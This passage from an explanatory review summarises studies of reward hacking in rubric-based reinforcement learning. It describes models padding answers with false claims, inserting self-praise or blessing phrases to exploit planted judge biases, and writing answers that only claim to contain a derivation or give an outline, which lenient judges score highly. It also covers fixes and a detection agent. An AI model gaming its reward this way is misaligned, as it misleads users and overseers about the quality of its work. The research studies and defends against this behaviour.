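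To look for such omissions, Mahmoud and colleagues compared the model before and after medical training with the strong verifier. When the three panel models judged with the rubric, they preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of prompts. When the same models judged without it, they preferred the original model's answers on 78.4%. Their average ratings without the rubric, on a scale from 1 to 7, show what changed:

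| Quality | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers had become almost three times as long and contained more false statements. About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact, a disclaimer or a heading, and only 8.6% was for avoiding errors or unwanted content. During training, the share of inclusion criteria that the answers satisfied rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while the share of avoidance criteria they satisfied fell slightly. A model that adds ten claims to an answer may satisfy several more criteria and lose little for the claims that are false.

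This explanation fits the data, but the researchers did not test it by changing the weights and retraining. They also told the judges without rubrics to count false claims and to prefer a short accurate answer to a long one with several errors. These criteria may have made the decline look larger than it would have to people. The two comparisons still show that the rubric gave too little weight to accuracy and brevity.

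The same problem affects HealthBench. The model trained with the strong verifier scored much higher than the original model on the benchmark's rubrics, but judges without rubrics rated its answers to the same prompts slightly worse overall, at 4.41 against 4.64. The decline was smaller than on the training rubrics, perhaps partly because HealthBench gives 22.5% of its weight to avoiding errors and unwanted content. A higher score on a physician-written rubric therefore does not by itself show that answers have improved overall.

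A stronger verifier helped even by this broader standard. Compared with the weak verifier, it reduced the fall in overall quality from about 2.3 points to 1 in medicine, and from about 1.7 to 0.3 in science.

### Repairing a rubric before training

Yang, Zhang and colleagues try to find omissions in a rubric before a policy can exploit them. One language model writes an answer that meets every criterion but has a serious flaw. If a separate judge confirms the flaw, another model revises the rubric to catch it. The cycle runs for up to seven rounds.

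Given pairs of answers in which one was known to be better, the repaired rubrics identified it 77.1% of the time, compared with 70.1% for rubrics written in one attempt and 74.0% for the best competing method. When a model criticised its own rubric without writing a flawed answer, the figure was only 71.7%. The repaired rubrics had hardly any more criteria than the originals, so most of the gain came from better wording and choice of criteria.

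Training three language models with the repaired rubrics gave the best result on 13 of 15 measures, including every measure that corrected for length or style, so longer answers do not explain the advantage. The researchers did not track how quality changed during training, so the results are only indirect evidence that the repairs reduced reward hacking. The method also depends on a judge detecting the flaw.

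### Changing the criteria at every step

*Rubric Dropout* (Yang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) leaves the rubric as written but removes a random share of its criteria from the reward at each training step. All 16 answers to a prompt are scored on the same remaining criteria, because otherwise GRPO would be comparing scores based on different criteria. A trick that satisfies one criterion gets no reward when that criterion is removed.

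Their analysis shows why this might favour broadly better answers. Let $\delta_k$ be the difference between an answer's mark on criterion $k$ and the group's average mark. Before rescaling, the answer's advantage is $u=\sum_k w_k\delta_k$. If the program drops each criterion independently with probability $f$, the advantage has

$$\text{mean}=(1-f)\,u\qquad \text{variance}=f(1-f)\sum_k w_k^2\delta_k^2$$

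Suppose one answer leads its group by 4 points on a single criterion, while another leads by 1 point on each of four criteria. With $f=0.5$, both have an average advantage of 2, but the standard deviation is 2 for the first answer and 1 for the second, so the signal to imitate the first is less reliable. Yang, Guo and colleagues offer this as an intuition and do not claim to have shown that it causes the improvement.

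They trained Qwen3 models with GPT-4o-mini as the verifier. Every 20 steps, a stronger judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, graded the models' answers to new questions. The table gives the judge's scores for the 8-billion-parameter model, at its best point and averaged over steps 400 to 600.

| Criteria dropped | HealthBench-Hard, best | HealthBench-Hard, late | ResearchQA, best | ResearchQA, late |
|---|---|---|---|---|
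| None | 31.2% | 28.2% | 67.5% | 50.4% |
| About 30% | 30.9% | 29.2% | 69.4% | 56.8% |
| About 50% | 31.5% | 30.1% | 69.8% | 57.4% |

Dropout mainly slowed the decline after the peak. On ResearchQA, a set of questions about scientific research, the score fell 21.5 points from its peak without dropout and 16.4 points with half the criteria dropped. A developer who could afford regular checks by the stronger judge, which costs about 20 times as much, could stop training near the peak and would then gain little from dropout. Each setting was run only once. At the smallest model size, dropping half the criteria gave no late improvement on the medical test.

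Dropping about 60% of the criteria lowered the late medical score to slightly below the result without dropout, presumably because too few criteria remained to cover the task. Another method gave more weight to the criteria on which a group's answers differed most. Those criteria provide much of the reward variance that a learner needs, but the late score was only 27.0%. Yang, Guo and colleagues suggest that this weighting concentrated training on the criteria the policy was learning to exploit.

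Duplicate criteria weaken dropout, because a trick still earns reward if one copy remains. With two copies and a dropout rate of 50%, independent dropout removes both only a quarter of the time. Grouping similar criteria and dropping them together removes both half the time, which improved the results further. Dropout cannot penalise an error that the rubric doesn't cover.

### Biases planted in the judge

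In ordinary training, nobody knows exactly which weaknesses a judge has or when a policy starts to exploit them. Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, therefore built known weaknesses into the scoring. They added 0.5 to the judge's ordinary score whenever an answer had a chosen feature: certain words, a phrase of blessing, self-praise, or a particular format. They kept the ordinary score as a reference.

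A Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters learned to exploit the bonus in six of eight runs. Exploitation began as early as step 68, for blessing phrases in health answers, and as late as step 478, for self-praise in an instruction-following task. The bonus was the same size each time, so its size cannot explain the difference in timing.

The timing was related to how often good answers already had the feature. Early in training, blessing phrases were about equally common in good and poor health answers. The odds of self-praise were about half as high in good answers as in poor ones, so training for quality initially discouraged it. Once the policy found a bias, it usually exploited it quickly, except for the required format, which the model often failed to produce even when asked.

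Exploiting the bias damaged the model's real performance. Training without a planted bias raised its HealthBench score from 42.8 to 47.4, while training with a bonus for self-praise lowered it to 36.1.

Wang, Hao and colleagues then built a detection agent, a language model that searches the training records for changes in high-scoring answers, without access to the ordinary scores or the bonuses. Its best version placed the start of exploitation within 20 steps of the reference point on average. Monitors that examined each step separately missed it in three of the six runs, because a phrase that looks harmless in one answer becomes suspicious only when it spreads. The agent does not correct the reward, and each test contained only one planted bias, though a real judge may have many.

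### Answers that only claim to be correct

Self-praise also appeared when no one had deliberately added a bonus for it. In *OPD Before RL*, Wang, Shi and colleagues (2026) compared two ways of preparing a model for rubric training. One version imitated complete answers from a teacher that had seen the rubric and been told to maximise the score. The other wrote its own text and learned to match the teacher's probabilities for each next token. Both then trained on rubric scores from Qwen3-32B.

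On science questions, the version that had imitated complete answers increasingly described good answers instead of writing them. One response to a prompt for a statistical physics derivation stated that it presented the derivation, was at least 7,000 words long and met the rubric criteria. It contained no derivation, but the judge gave it 1.000. An answer from the other version, which included formulas, scored 0.648.

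After 600 steps, a search for such claims flagged 75.2% of the first version's answers and 1.7% of the second's. The researchers had the same judge grade the flagged answers again, with instructions to quote supporting text and give no credit for claims alone. A program then checked the quotations.

| Preparation | Original average score | After regrading |
|---|---|---|
| Imitating complete answers | 0.830 | 0.404 |
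| Matching the teacher's probabilities | 0.894 | 0.889 |

Nearly all of the drop came from the new instructions, and checking the quotations lowered the average by only another 0.02. The judge could recognise the missing content but had not checked for it carefully enough. Regrading covered only answers with suspicious phrases, so it could have missed other tricks in either version.

The instruction to maximise the score was not the only cause. When the researchers removed it from the teacher's prompt, the model that imitated complete answers learned another trick during rubric training. Asked why solid-state drives do not need defragmentation, it wrote an outline telling the reader to provide a quantitative example and discuss performance. The judge gave the outline 30 out of 30. Regrading lowered that run's average from 0.677 to 0.362.

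Such generous marking also removes the differences in reward that GRPO uses. In the run whose average fell from 0.830 to 0.404, the judge had originally given full marks to all eight answers in 41.2% of the groups. If one answer in such a group contained a real derivation and the other seven only promised one, the rubric reward would not favour the answer with the derivation. Only length penalties or other parts of the reward could separate the answers.

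Stricter grading can restore some of these differences. Wang, Shi and colleagues used it only to evaluate answers, so their results do not show whether a policy trained with it would write real derivations or find new ways to satisfy the judge.
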